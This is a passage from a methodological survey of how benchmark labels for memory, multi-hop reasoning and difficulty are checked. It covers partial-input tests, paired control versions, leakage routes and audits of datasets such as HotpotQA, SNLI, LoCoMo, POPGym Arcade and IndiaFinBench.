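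Rathi and colleagues deliberately write requests that don't reveal that information is missing. They argue that ordinary memory questions are too easy, because a question like "What messaging platform does the team use?" makes it clear that the system should look for a stored fact. They therefore avoid phrases such as "the way I usually do it". This is a good reason, since an assistant has to recognise when the past matters, but such a phrase would also have shown the agent that one particular café was right. "Which year was higher?" leaves out even more, yet any reader can see that something is missing.

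The runs with history have a related weakness. When a prompt contains a few old messages and one of them mentions Blue Bottle, an agent will probably order from Blue Bottle, whether or not the message settles the choice. Morgan mentioned a habit in January and might reasonably want something else months later. Two successes show that GPT-5.6-Luna interprets the hint as the task's author did, but not that this interpretation is correct.

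Two more runs would distinguish these possibilities. In the first, the tester would change the café named in the January message and check whether the order changes with it. In the second, the agent would have no history but could ask a simulated Morgan one question. If it then ordered correctly, the task would require the information but not memory. Morgan might still prefer an assistant that remembers, because answering the same question every morning is tiresome, but memory would then be a convenience rather than a requirement.

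## Training agents with and without the hidden information

All the checks so far run an already trained language model on one item at a time. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long built tasks meant to need memory, but they usually test them on agents trained from scratch. These agents learn by trial and error to collect reward in an environment, such as a game. The environment is partly observable if the agent sees only part of its current state, so two situations that call for different actions can look the same. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023), which presents a collection of such environments, describes real-world applications as "often partially observable, thus requiring memory". Whether a task is partly observable depends on how it is built, but the claim that it requires memory has to be tested on agents.

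### What Battleship hides

In the game Battleship, a player fires at the squares of a grid to sink hidden ships. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the game to illustrate three levels of information. At the lowest level, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. At the middle level, which the paper calls perfect memory, the agent sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses, so it has nothing left to remember. At the highest level, it also sees the ships.

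In this version of Battleship, four ships cover 14 of 100 squares. An agent that sees the ships can finish in 14 shots, but memory alone can't reliably achieve this, because earlier shots don't reveal where an untouched ship lies. The middle level is therefore the fair target for an agent with memory.

Losing the record of earlier shots clearly matters in Battleship, but hiding information doesn't always make memory useful. Sometimes an agent can do the task with what remains visible. Tao and colleagues mention versions of two balancing tasks with random noise added to the readings, where agents without memory already do well. In other cases, agents fail for another reason, such as a network that is too small, and restoring the hidden information doesn't help.

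Results on simulated walking robots can depart far from the label. Researchers often make these tasks partly observable by hiding either the positions or the speeds of the robot's joints. Tao and colleagues compared memoryless agents that could see everything with agents that saw less but used a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. More often than not, the recurrent agents did better. Memory could at best have recovered the hidden readings, which the memoryless agents already had, so the recurrent network must also have made learning easier in some other way. Its whole advantage therefore can't be credited to memory.

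### Memory improvability

Tao and colleagues call an environment "memory improvable" if agents with more information about its state score higher than agents with less, other factors being roughly equal. The floor is the score of a memoryless agent that sees only partial information, and the ceiling is the score of an agent with perfect memory or the full state. If the two are far apart, an agent that scores above the floor probably did so by remembering.

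To look for such gaps, they tried different training settings for each environment and kind of agent, then trained with the best settings 30 times from different random starting points. They also trained three kinds of agent with memory to check that these agents' scores fell between the floor and the ceiling.

Their benchmark, POBAX, has eleven environments, including Battleship, two mazes, two tasks in which a rover tests rocks with an unreliable sensor, and two walking robots that observe only speeds. They left out a third maze because it was too hard to explore. For the survival game Crafter, they created a gap by also hiding the player's inventory. The finding that all eleven are memory improvable therefore partly reflects how they were chosen, as with the verified tasks in DolphinBench.

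The paper plots the gaps but doesn't report them as numbers. For one environment, T-Maze, the gap can be calculated from the rules. A sign at the start of a corridor shows the agent which way to turn at the far end. The agent gets a reward of 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one. An agent without memory can only guess at the junction, so it averages (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95, while an agent that remembers the sign gets 4. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the gap is 2.05, or about half the maximum.

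### Other differences between floor and ceiling

Six of these environments only loosely meet the condition "other factors roughly equal", because the gap between ceiling and floor combines the effect of information with the effect of a different kind of agent. For both rover tasks and both speed-only robots, the ceiling comes from a recurrent network and the floor from a memoryless one. The Crafter ceiling comes from a transformer, which also has memory, and the Battleship ceiling is the calculated average of an optimal strategy.

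Tao and colleagues used a recurrent network for the rover's ceiling because it learned better "even with a fully observable state". But their perfect-memory version keeps only the latest reading from each rock. The sensor is right only 75% of the time from the far side of the grid, so several readings of a rock give more information than one. The recurrent network may have done better partly because it combined readings, which would be a real use of memory.

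The Battleship floor has a different problem. The game doesn't let agents fire at the same square twice, so they don't need to remember where they have already fired. A player firing at random without repeats would need about 94 shots on average, while one that could repeat shots would need many more. The environment still tests whether an agent can use earlier hits to aim.

### Two versions of every game

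*POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) allows a cleaner comparison. It has ten games, each with a fully observable and a partly observable version. Both versions have the same rules, rewards, controls and image size, so the same network can play either one. In Navigator, for example, the agent has to reach a treasure without touching explosives. The fully observable version always shows the whole board, while the partly observable version shows it only at the first step.

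They define two quantities. Write R(m, full) for the average score of agents with memory module m when nothing is hidden, and R(m, hidden) for their average score in the other version. The observability gap is

gap(m) = R(m, full) − R(m, hidden).

For a memoryless agent, a large gap is evidence that the game needs memory. For an agent with memory, a small gap can mean that the memory makes up for the missing information. The memory bias is

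bias(m) = R(m, full) − R(none, full),

where "none" stands for the memoryless agent. If the full version really shows everything an agent needs, remembering can't help there, so any difference must come from something else the module changes, such as how easily the network learns.

NoisyPole, in which the agent balances a pole while random noise disturbs the readings, shows why it matters to train agents both with and without the hidden information. On the hard level with information hidden, the memoryless agent scored 0.66 and an agent with a memory module called LRU scored 0.97, a gain of 0.31. With nothing hidden, the scores were 0.70 and 0.97, a gain of 0.27, so only 0.04 of the first gain is specific to hiding the information.

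In this case, the memory bias may partly reflect a real benefit of memory. If noise affects what the agent sees, earlier images could help it estimate the true position. Memory would then be useful even in the "full" version, so the control would fail.

In general, the gain from adding memory to the hidden version splits into two parts:

R(m, hidden) − R(none, hidden) = bias(m) + [gap(none) − gap(m)].

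The part in brackets is the reduction in the observability gap. It corresponds to the basic comparison between flagged and unflagged items, except that here both groups contain the same games.

### The main results

Wang and colleagues trained each kind of agent five times on every game at each of three difficulty levels. The table shows their published scores for the memoryless agent and five of the seven memory modules, averaged over all 30 combinations of game and difficulty. Individual scores can range from −1 to 1. The last two columns were calculated before rounding.

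| Memory module | Nothing hidden | Information hidden | Observability gap | Memory bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.36 | – |
| LRU | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| MinGRU | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.12 |
| Gated Delta Network | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 | −0.28 |
| Transformer | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.32 |
| Test-time training | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.01 | −0.46 |

The memoryless agent lost about two thirds of its average score when information was hidden, which is good evidence that the collection as a whole needs memory. LRU recovered much of this loss. MinGRU scored barely higher than the memoryless agent, and the other three modules did slightly or clearly worse.

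All five biases are negative, so on average adding a memory module hurt the agents when they had nothing to remember. One reason may be that the modules keep using old images that no longer matter. In a pole-balancing game, Wang and colleagues replaced one early image with noise and found that the noise could still change an LRU agent's action 50 steps later.

Poor tuning is another possible reason. The researchers used the same training settings for every module, after trying them with the memoryless agent on only three modules. The three modules with the worst biases in the table were not among those tried, and their scores might improve considerably with settings of their own.

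The small negative bias for LRU depends on a single game, Tetris. Without Tetris, the bias would be about +0.02. The memoryless agent's average and spread on Tetris are identical to two decimals in both versions at all three levels. This could be a copying error, since separately trained agents would normally differ a little.

The observability gap is easy to misread on its own. Agents with the test-time training module have almost no gap, but only because they did badly both with and without the hidden information. The module also has the largest gap reduction in the table, 0.36, even though adding it lowered the score with hidden information from 0.18 to 0.08. As in the basic comparison for language models, the difference can grow just because the control got worse, so authors should also publish all four scores.

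### When a gap is missing

If a memoryless agent shows no observability gap, the game may not need memory, or the agent may not have learned the game at all. The agent failed to learn AutoEncode, in which it watches a sequence of cards and then has to play them back in reverse order. The fully observable version leaves the cards on the screen, and the other version shows each card only once. The memoryless agent scored between 0.25 and 0.27 in both versions at every level, about what guessing among four suits would give, and the agents with memory did no better.

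Five people also played the games. On the easy level of AutoEncode, they averaged 0.79 with the cards visible and 0.28 with them hidden. Hiding the cards made the task harder for people, so the lack of a gap in the agents' scores shows only that they hadn't learned to read the answer off the screen. On the easy and medium levels of Navigator, people scored 0.94 in both versions, presumably because they remembered the board, while the memoryless agent fell from 0.88 to −0.20 on the easy level.

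Researchers can therefore interpret the lack of a gap between agents with and without the hidden information only if the agents do well when nothing is hidden. Even then, the result may change with the training method. According to Tao and colleagues, the original POPGym results suggested that memory doesn't help in Battleship, but their own agents did better with memory. They attribute such conflicts to differences in tuning and testing. In one of their mazes, running 256 copies of the game in parallel instead of 64 generally improved performance, even though the total amount of play was the same.

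The gap can also differ in size when the rule for hiding information stays the same. In CartPole, another pole-balancing game, the partly observable version hides the cart and pole after the first step and leaves arrows that show their speeds. The memoryless agent's gap was 0.13 on the easy level and 0.64 on the hard one. Both levels are correctly labeled partly observable, but agents need memory far more on the hard one.

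These gaps are measured over whole games, so an environment can pass the test even if most of its individual decisions don't need memory. In T-Maze, only the turn at the end of the corridor requires the agent to remember the sign, and in Battleship, the first shot requires no memory. A whole-game gap is enough for comparing memory modules, but a language-model benchmark that labels every question separately also needs each question checked individually.

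### A control task for language models

Language-model benchmarks could use paired versions too. Each flagged question in EnterpriseMem-Bench could have a twin that leaves nothing out. The twin of "Which year was higher?" would be "Was Apple's revenue higher in 2022 or 2023?", with the same correct query, answer and position in the conversation. The twin shouldn't require memory, so any gain from adding memory would come from something else, such as seeing examples of the right format.

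This control would be better than an unrelated question in the middle of the conversation, because that question might need an easier or harder query. It would also take little work. The script already has the values each twin would have to include, although someone would need to write the new wording for each template. Running 1,100 twins on five models, with and without memory, would take 11,000 answers, less than a third as many as the original experiment.

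Testers can give the same language model both versions of a question without training a new one for each, so differences in training can't explain the result. But if the model fails both versions because it can't write the query, the pair provides no evidence about memory.

DolphinBench could also use twins, with Morgan's request becoming "Please order one small latte from Blue Bottle for pickup." An agent with several years of messages should do this as reliably as one with none. If it did worse, perhaps because an old message about another café confused it, the memory system would be causing errors on a task that doesn't need it. Testing only the original request wouldn't show this, because an agent without the history has little chance of choosing the right café.

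## Audits that found shortcuts, wrong labels and leaked cues

The best-known built-in label to fail an audit comes from HotpotQA, a reading benchmark released in 2018. Paid workers wrote each question so that answering it would require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, which is called multi-hop reasoning. The label "needs two paragraphs", like "requires memory" in EnterpriseMem-Bench, records what the question writer intended.

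### One paragraph was often enough

Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs, the two its author used and eight distractors on similar subjects. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested the multi-hop label with a model that couldn't combine paragraphs. BERT, an early language model, read each paragraph separately, proposed an answer and estimated whether the paragraph contained one. The program kept the answer from the paragraph rated most likely to contain one. It scored 67.08 out of 100 on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. The best system on the public leaderboard scored 69.76, though on a different set of questions.

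One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects. Readers are supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that bonobos were once called pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without the paragraph about the reserve.

People could take the same shortcut. On 200 of these linked questions, graduate students scored 87.37 with all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82.06 with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing. Min and colleagues then went through 100 linked questions by hand.

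| What the question needed | Questions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27 |
| One paragraph, because no distractor offered a rival answer | 35 |
| One paragraph, because part of the question was enough | 26 |
| One paragraph, because the question had only one step | 8 |
| Unclear, because the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous | 4 |

Only about a quarter of the linked questions were labeled correctly. Questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first, were correctly labeled more often. The single-paragraph model did little better than chance on most of these comparison questions.

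The 35 questions with weak distractors are worded well enough, and they would need both paragraphs if the other eight paragraphs described several animals. Min and colleagues tried to repair such questions by choosing the distractors that most misled their own model, and its score fell from 67.08 to 46.84. But when they retrained the model on questions with such distractors, its score recovered to 60.10. Most of the drop had occurred because the distractors were unfamiliar to that particular model, and the shortcut was still there. Any benchmark that filters its items against a single model, as DolphinBench does, could have the same problem when it is used to test another model.

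### Building the dependence into the question

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, tried to make the difficulty label true by construction. They consider a model that can answer each step of a question correctly with probability p, and can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability r. Working through all k steps succeeds with probability at most p^k, while skipping to the last step can succeed with probability r, however long the chain is. If p is 90% and r is 70%, working through a four-step question succeeds at most 66% of the time, so the model does better by skipping, and the advantage of skipping grows as steps are added. A sound question therefore needs r to be well below p^k.

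They collected single-step questions from five existing datasets and joined pairs in which the answer to one appears in the other. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" To check that the second question depended on the first, they deleted the linking name and had trained models answer what remained ("Who succeeded ___?"), given the right paragraph among nine distractors. They rejected the second question if the models still did well. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed.

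A similar filter removed opening questions that the models could answer without any paragraph, and kept the other 74.5%. Trivedi and colleagues drew the distractors in the final contexts from paragraphs that answer other questions in the pool, which makes the distractors harder to dismiss. They also designed the split so that no step, answer or supporting paragraph in the training set would recur in the test set.

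The rebuilt questions in MuSiQue were much harder to answer through shortcuts. A model limited to one paragraph scored about 30 points lower than on earlier datasets. The best multi-step model scored 49.8, which was 28.2 points below the human score of 78.0. On one earlier dataset, the gap was only 3.4 points (79.8 to 83.2).

Some of this difficulty follows from the selection, because the filters removed what models of the same general type could solve. Trivedi and colleagues therefore also tried an older kind of neural network, which scored 13.6. That is weak evidence, since the older network may read too poorly to find shortcuts. Repeating the filter on the finished validation questions with newly trained models is a better test, and 79.0% of the second steps passed. The label is therefore right far more often than it would have been for the original pool, but roughly one in five second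 steps that had passed the filter once failed it with the new models.

MuSiQue is still in use, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) evaluates models on all 2,417 of its answerable development questions. The paper excluded 22 of the 19,938 training questions from its training data because they matched a development question or one of its steps, so the separation between the two sets was very good but not perfect. The filter for questions that models can answer without a paragraph is a bigger worry, because it depends on what models knew in 2021. Current models know much more of what is in Wikipedia, so some steps that needed a paragraph then probably don't now. A label that marks a question as dependent on a document can therefore become wrong even if the question stays the same. Questions about a private conversation are safer, because their answers aren't in any model's training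 data unless the benchmark is.

### Reading the label from part of the item

A stateless run is one kind of partial-input test, which removes part of an item and checks whether a model still does well. The classic example concerns SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Paid workers saw a caption such as "Two dogs are running through a field" and wrote three sentences: one that must be true, one that might be true and one that can't be true. The workers wrote each sentence to fit its label, so the labels are fixed by construction.

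Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the workers' sentences. It found the right label 67.0% of the time, though without the captions it should have had to guess. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 34.3% of the time. On the two test sets of a later collection, MultiNLI, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

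The workers' writing habits revealed the labels. They often wrote contradictions by adding "no" or "nobody", and true sentences by replacing "dog" with "animal". Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, because the sample answer for the two dogs includes "animals" and "outdoors", and both words became signs of a true sentence. No single pair looks faulty, and the pattern appears only across thousands of pairs, so an author who rereads the items one at a time will miss it.

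One strong model of the time scored 93.4% on the pairs the simple classifier got right and 72.7% on the pairs it got wrong. The model may have relied on the same cues, or the first group of pairs may be easier for other reasons. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which examines models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, points out that a successful partial-input test shows only that a cue exists. To find out whether a judge uses a cue, the paper moves the cue within the record of the agent's run and leaves the error in place, so that any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

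A step's position can also reveal its label. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines labels that mark the decisive mistake in a failed run. In τ-bench, a set of tasks for customer-service agents, replaying the run could verify such a step in only 11.1% of failures. For the rest, the label follows a convention and usually marks the step where the agent gave up. When few failures have a real decisive step, a rule that always picks the last step therefore almost always matches the label. When the study scored only the verified cases, rules based on position did little better than chance.

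In these two examples, the label is the answer the model has to produce. "Requires memory" isn't the answer to "Which year was higher?", so a readable memory label does less harm if the test measures how well a system uses its history. It would invalidate a test of whether a system can identify when to consult its history.

### When the partial-input test fails

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows that a dataset can contain a shortcut even if models do badly when part of each item is removed. It describes a version of SNLI with one code word in each sentence. The two code words together give the label, so A and B mean "true", A and F mean "contradiction", and so on. Neither sentence alone reveals anything about the label, so every partial-input test gives a chance-level score. A model that sees both sentences can score 100% by learning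 nine combinations, without understanding either sentence.

The real data also contained a milder case. A BERT model given only the worker's sentence was right 70.10% of the time. Adding the last noun of the caption raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the pairs it had missed. For instance, given "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", the model correctly answered "contradiction". In the training data, children near a camera are usually smiling.

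A stateless run also can't detect a shortcut that uses only a small part of the history, such as copying from recent queries, which may explain the success on the ninth Apple question. Testers can look for such shortcuts by supplying only a small part of the history, such as the last query or a list of the companies mentioned.

Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, gave GPT-6.1 Sol at most ten retrieved conversations for each of the 500 questions in LongMemEval. For 34 questions, the retrieved conversations left out at least one that the benchmark lists as evidence, yet the model answered 11 of the 34 correctly. It may have used the remaining evidence or guessed, but either way it didn't need all the listed evidence for those 11. The same proportion may not hold for the other questions, because the 34 were the ones where the search missed evidence rather than a random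 sample.

### Wrong answers in LoCoMo

An audit can also check the labels and reference answers against the source material, without running a model. The questions in LoCoMo, a widely cited memory benchmark from 2024, are about ten long conversations between pairs of fictional people. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports 99 wrong reference answers among 1,540 questions, or 6.4%.

In one of them, the correct answer in the key is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker only mentions "this beauty", and the picture's caption is "a red sports car". The model of the car appears only in the search phrase used to find the picture, which no memory system receives. This question fails on sufficiency, and an oracle run would have exposed it. Another 24 questions attribute a remark to the wrong person, so a system that tracks who is speaking will contradict the key.

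Penfield Labs estimates that a perfect system could score at most about 93.6%. The figure is rough because a lenient judge may accept a correct answer that differs from a faulty key. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) give the error count some outside support. In *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, they write that they had found many of the same errors before they saw the 6.4% estimate.

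*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in a reference answer. A character named Melanie mentions a charity race "last Saturday", but the reference answer is Sunday. When a model answered "Saturday", two human annotators marked it wrong because they followed the reference. A language model acting as judge checked the conversation and accepted the answer. The annotators agreed only because they used the same faulty key, so agreement between annotators is poor evidence that a key is right.

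Penfield Labs also tested GPT-4o mini, the judge that decides whether an answer matches the key. They generated deliberately wrong but on-topic answers to all 1,540 questions, and the judge accepted 62.81% of these answers. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date. The wrong answers it accepted were mostly vague ones that identified the subject and omitted every detail.

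The testers wrote these answers to fool the judge, so we can't assume that it accepts 63% of ordinary mistakes. How much the judge's leniency raises a system's score depends on how often the system is vague. Take two invented systems that both answer 60% of questions correctly. One is vague on another 30% and makes specific errors on the last 10%, so it scores about 60 + 19 + 1 = 80%. The other makes specific errors on the remaining 40% and scores about 64%. The scores differ by 16 points even though the systems remember equally well. But leniency raises the scores of two equally vague systems by about the same amount, so Penfield Labs goes too far in concluding that nobody can interpret score differences smaller than 63 points.

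### Categories that overlap

LoCoMo sorts its questions into types such as single-hop, multi-hop, temporal and open-domain, and researchers report a score for each. Petrov and colleagues object that many questions fit several types. In another of their examples, a question asks what Jon and Gina have in common, and the reference answer is that both lost their jobs and decided to start businesses. The answers to two other questions show that contemporary is also the favourite dance style of both, so a system that replied "they both love contemporary dance" would be right but wouldn't match the reference answer.

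Their more serious objection is that some answers aren't in the conversation. One question asks about John's financial status, and the expected answer is "Middle-class or wealthy". The listed evidence is John's remark that his children have so much while others don't. Another asks whether Caroline would likely own books by Dr. Seuss, given that she has mentioned owning classic children's books.

Petrov and colleagues call these reasoning tasks that the benchmark presents as memory tasks. They are partly right, because a system can store Caroline's remark perfectly and still get the question wrong, so failures are weak evidence of poor memory. A system with no memory might also guess "yes". But the remark still helps, and a good assistant should draw such conclusions from what it remembers. The objection comes from a company whose product stores facts in fixed fields, and such a product would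 suffer most from questions that no stated fact answers, but the examples are convincing regardless of who found them.

### Controls that should change nothing

A negative control is a test in which a sound procedure should leave the result unchanged. Chanhnourack used several while developing Archivist, a memory system that scored 479 and 475 out of 500 in two runs on LongMemEval.

Chanhnourack tested a verifier, a step in which a model checks a draft answer against the evidence and may revise it, on both wrong and correct drafts. It fixed 3 of 12 wrong drafts but made 11 of 58 correct ones wrong. Testing only on wrong drafts would have made the verifier look like an improvement. At those rates, a system with 475 correct answers would lose about 90 of them and gain about 6, so Chanhnourack rejected the verifier.

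Such controls need enough questions to detect damage. Another change, which gave one model more effort and a different way of running, broke none of the 60 questions in its control, but the model scored 15 and 9 points lower in the full runs than before. The true rate of damage was about 3.4%. At that rate, a control of 60 questions has a 13% chance (0.966^60) of finding no damage. It would take 87 questions to reduce that chance to 5%.

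Two further controls tested for leakage. Chanhnourack shuffled the reference answers among the questions and checked that the system still retrieved exactly the same material. He also renamed the question identifiers, which should have changed nothing unless the system had stored rules for particular questions. The code for these stages isn't public, so nobody else can repeat the checks, but the idea is simple to copy. EnterpriseMem-Bench would fail a version of it, because shuffling its lists of needed keys would change the prompts in every condition with memory.

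### How labels reach the system under test

Leakage in memory benchmarks takes at least four routes, and published work documents a case of each.

A question's wording can reveal that a stored fact exists. "When did Melanie run a charity race?" can only be about something from an earlier conversation, and it repeats words from the message that answers it. These cues indicate both that a system should search and what it should search for. DolphinBench deliberately leaves such hints out of its requests.

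The prompt can reveal the question's type. According to Li and colleagues, the usual procedure for LoCoMo adds an instruction that depends on the type. They tested GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without this instruction and found that it distorted the pattern of scores, raising them most on temporal and adversarial questions. Adversarial questions have a false premise or no answer in the conversation, so the system should decline or point out the conflict. Telling the system that a question is adversarial practically gives it the answer. It is fair for a system to infer the type from the question's wording, since it could do the same for a real user.

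Evidence annotations can narrow the search before a system runs. The highest LongMemEval score that Chanhnourack found was 481 out of 500, from the agentmemory project. Its published files show that it ran on the version of the benchmark containing only the conversations with evidence, an average of 1.9 per question instead of roughly 40 to 60, so the relevant conversations had already been found. Chanhnourack fairly describes this as a difference in conditions, not a verdict on the method, but the result is an oracle run and doesn't belong in a ranking of memory systems.

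Developers can also tune a system on the questions that later test it. Chanhnourack acknowledges using all 500 questions to develop Archivist. On those questions, the full system answered 474 correctly with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 454 for a simpler search. On LoCoMo, its advantage over the simpler search was 2.02 points of F1 in one run, but fell to −0.04 when the scoring counted only the final answer line. Tuning is an obvious possible reason that the gain failed to carry over, but the two tests also used different models and scoring rules, which could explain it too.

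### Rules against leakage

*S3Mem* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets explicit rules for what information each part of its memory system can use. The part that writes memories receives only the raw history, and normally not the question. The part that chooses evidence receives the question and the stored memories, but no reference answers or feedback from the judge. The part that arranges the evidence for the answering model can't retry based on that model's answer. The paper reports any analysis that uses extra information separately from the main results.

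These rules would have ruled out the leak in EnterpriseMem-Bench and the evidence-only file. They don't mention the benchmark's question types, and they cover only what happens during the test. Training needs its own rule, and the paper is hard to follow on this point. Su and colleagues say they trained the evidence selector on data from environments separate from the test items. But their audit of the training data lists 1,086 labelled examples from a file derived from EMemBench, one of their three test benchmarks. The file may well contain different games and questions from those in the test. Retraining without the 1,086 examples would show whether they contributed to the result.

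A written rule also depends on the developer noticing every path information can take. Shuffling the annotations tests all of these paths at once, so the two approaches work best together.

### Removing the overlap between cue and question

*Locomo-Plus* tries to prevent models from using wording as a shortcut. In one example, a user mentions preparing for an important exam and wanting to avoid distractions. Much later, the user asks whether to start a new TV series. The question doesn't mention the exam or hint that anything from the past matters.

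To build such items, Li and colleagues had a language model write short exchanges that imply something about a person, and human reviewers kept the ones worth remembering. A model then wrote a later question for each exchange that depends on it but doesn't resemble it. The researchers used automatic measures of shared words (BM25) and similar meaning (MPNet) to remove pairs that were too similar. Annotators confirmed that a helpful reply would need the earlier exchange, and the researchers inserted the remaining pairs into LoCoMo's long conversations.

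| System | Original LoCoMo | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full conversation | 71.78 | 26.06 |
| GPT-4o, full conversation | 62.99 | 21.05 |
| GPT-4o with Mem0 | 57.24 | 15.80 |
| GPT-4o with the best of three search methods | 45.32 | 15.55 |

The low scores are good evidence that few of the items have easy shortcuts, since models that could often produce the right reply without the remark would presumably also do so with it. It is less clear whether the failures come from memory. A model might remember the exam and still answer the question about the series on its merits, as many people would. In a separate test on 100 cases, performance on such items collapsed as Li and colleagues lengthened the conversation. This suggests that the models could connect the remark to the question when the two were close together, and that distance caused at least part of the loss.

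Comparisons between kinds of system need more care because the filter removed pairs in which the question and the remark have similar meanings. Ordinary search methods use that similarity to find old messages, so their poor results on the new items are partly a product of the filter. The search methods in the table use different similarity models from the filter, which weakens the effect but is unlikely to remove it. An assistant also needs to remember earlier remarks that are similar to the question, as when a user mentions an exam and later asks about exam technique. A simple search would probably do well on that request.

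## Built-in levels compared with difficulty measured on models

Many benchmarks sort their items into "easy", "medium" and "hard" before any model has tried them. Calling an item "hard" is a prediction that models will fail it more often, and accuracy at each level tests that prediction directly. A label such as "requires memory" describes what an item depends on, so it can be right even when models score higher on the flagged questions than on the unflagged ones.

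### Counting reasoning steps

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) introduces IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about the rules of India's securities regulator and central bank. Each question comes with a passage and is labelled easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps it requires. Easy questions ask for one fact, medium ones combine several clauses or need a calculation, and hard ones span several regulations or need complicated arithmetic. If the levels worked as intended, accuracy would fall from easy to medium to hard. It did so for only 3 of the 12 models, the first three in the table. The last row is calculated from the published results.

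| Model | Easy (160 questions) | Medium (182) | Hard (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.4% | 76.4% | 73.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82.5% | 74.7% | 81.2% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Average of all 12 models | 80.1% | 80.2% | 80.1% |

Seven of the 12 models did better on the hard questions than on the easy ones. But there are only 64 hard questions, so luck can move a score a long way. If a model would get 80% of such questions right in the long run, the standard error of its score on 64 of them is

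√(0.8 × 0.2 / 64) = 0.05, or 5 points.

A model with a true accuracy of 80% will score within about 10 points of that in 19 tests out of 20. The margin for the difference between the easy and hard scores is about 12 points. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall of 14.4 points clearly exceeds that margin, and LLaMA-3.3-70B's rise of 11.2 points is borderline.

When one model's accuracy doesn't fall steadily from easy to hard questions, that is therefore weak evidence against the levels. If a model's true accuracy were 85% on easy questions, 80% on medium ones and 75% on hard ones, chance alone would break the steady decline in about 3 tests out of 10. A steady decline in one model is also weak evidence for the levels, because about 2 of the 12 models would show one even if the levels were unrelated to difficulty.

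The average is more informative, and it is almost exactly the same at every level. Based on the benchmark's item statistics, the difference between the easy and hard averages has a margin of error of about 7 points. The true margin is probably a little wider because the questions come from only 34 documents. The levels could still have a modest effect, but the 15- or 20-point drop that many readers would expect between "easy" and "hard" is very unlikely.

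Pall suggests that the clues in hard questions are often explicit, while medium questions can depend on a single subtle clause. This is plausible, though nobody has tested it, and it would fit Kordi and colleagues' finding that the number of reasoning steps barely correlated with difficulty on one of their two mathematics datasets.

In the same benchmark, the type of task, also a built-in label, predicts failure much better than the difficulty level does. Average accuracy was 67.2% on numerical reasoning and 91.5% on deciding whether two passages contradict each other, although always answering "no" would have scored 85.5% on the second task. If many of the questions labelled hard are about contradictions, they could mask a real effect of extra steps. Comparing the levels within each task would show whether they do.

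The scoring rule may also have distorted the results. The accuracies in the table come from strict text matching, under which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.1% overall. When a second model judged the substance of the answers, Gemini scored 94.8%, the highest of the 12 models. Pall attributes Gemini's decline across the levels to the scoring, which leaves only two models whose accuracy fell across the levels as expected.

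### Levels that do predict failure

The levels in *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) do much better. This benchmark tests whether models can write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing exactly what a computer system must do. The model writes each specification from an English description. A program then works through every state the system can reach and checks that the required properties hold.

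The level depends on which language features the original specification uses. Basic specifications describe a single process with simple data. Intermediate ones involve several processes or modules, and advanced ones use features such as guarantees about what must eventually happen. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 specifications.

| Level | Specifications | Correct attempts | Attempts that failed because of mismatched names |
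|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35 | 26 of 105 (25%) | 53 (50%) |
| Intermediate | 34 | 2 of 102 (2%) | 58 (57%) |
| Advanced | 31 | 2 of 93 (2%) | 63 (68%) |

The 23-point drop from basic to intermediate is too large to be luck. Even if the three models always succeeded and failed together, so that the 35 basic specifications gave only 35 independent results, the margin of error would be about 15 points. The results don't separate intermediate from advanced, because the models failed nearly everything at both levels. Models stronger than these three, which date from 2025, might show a difference.

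Accuracy falls at every step for only one of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 26%, 3% and 0%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved one intermediate and one advanced specification, a tiny rise in percentage terms, and GPT-5 solved no intermediate specifications and one advanced one. Counting the models that decline steadily is a poor test of these levels, because a single solved specification can make them look bad. It is better to report the size of the difference between levels with its margin of error.

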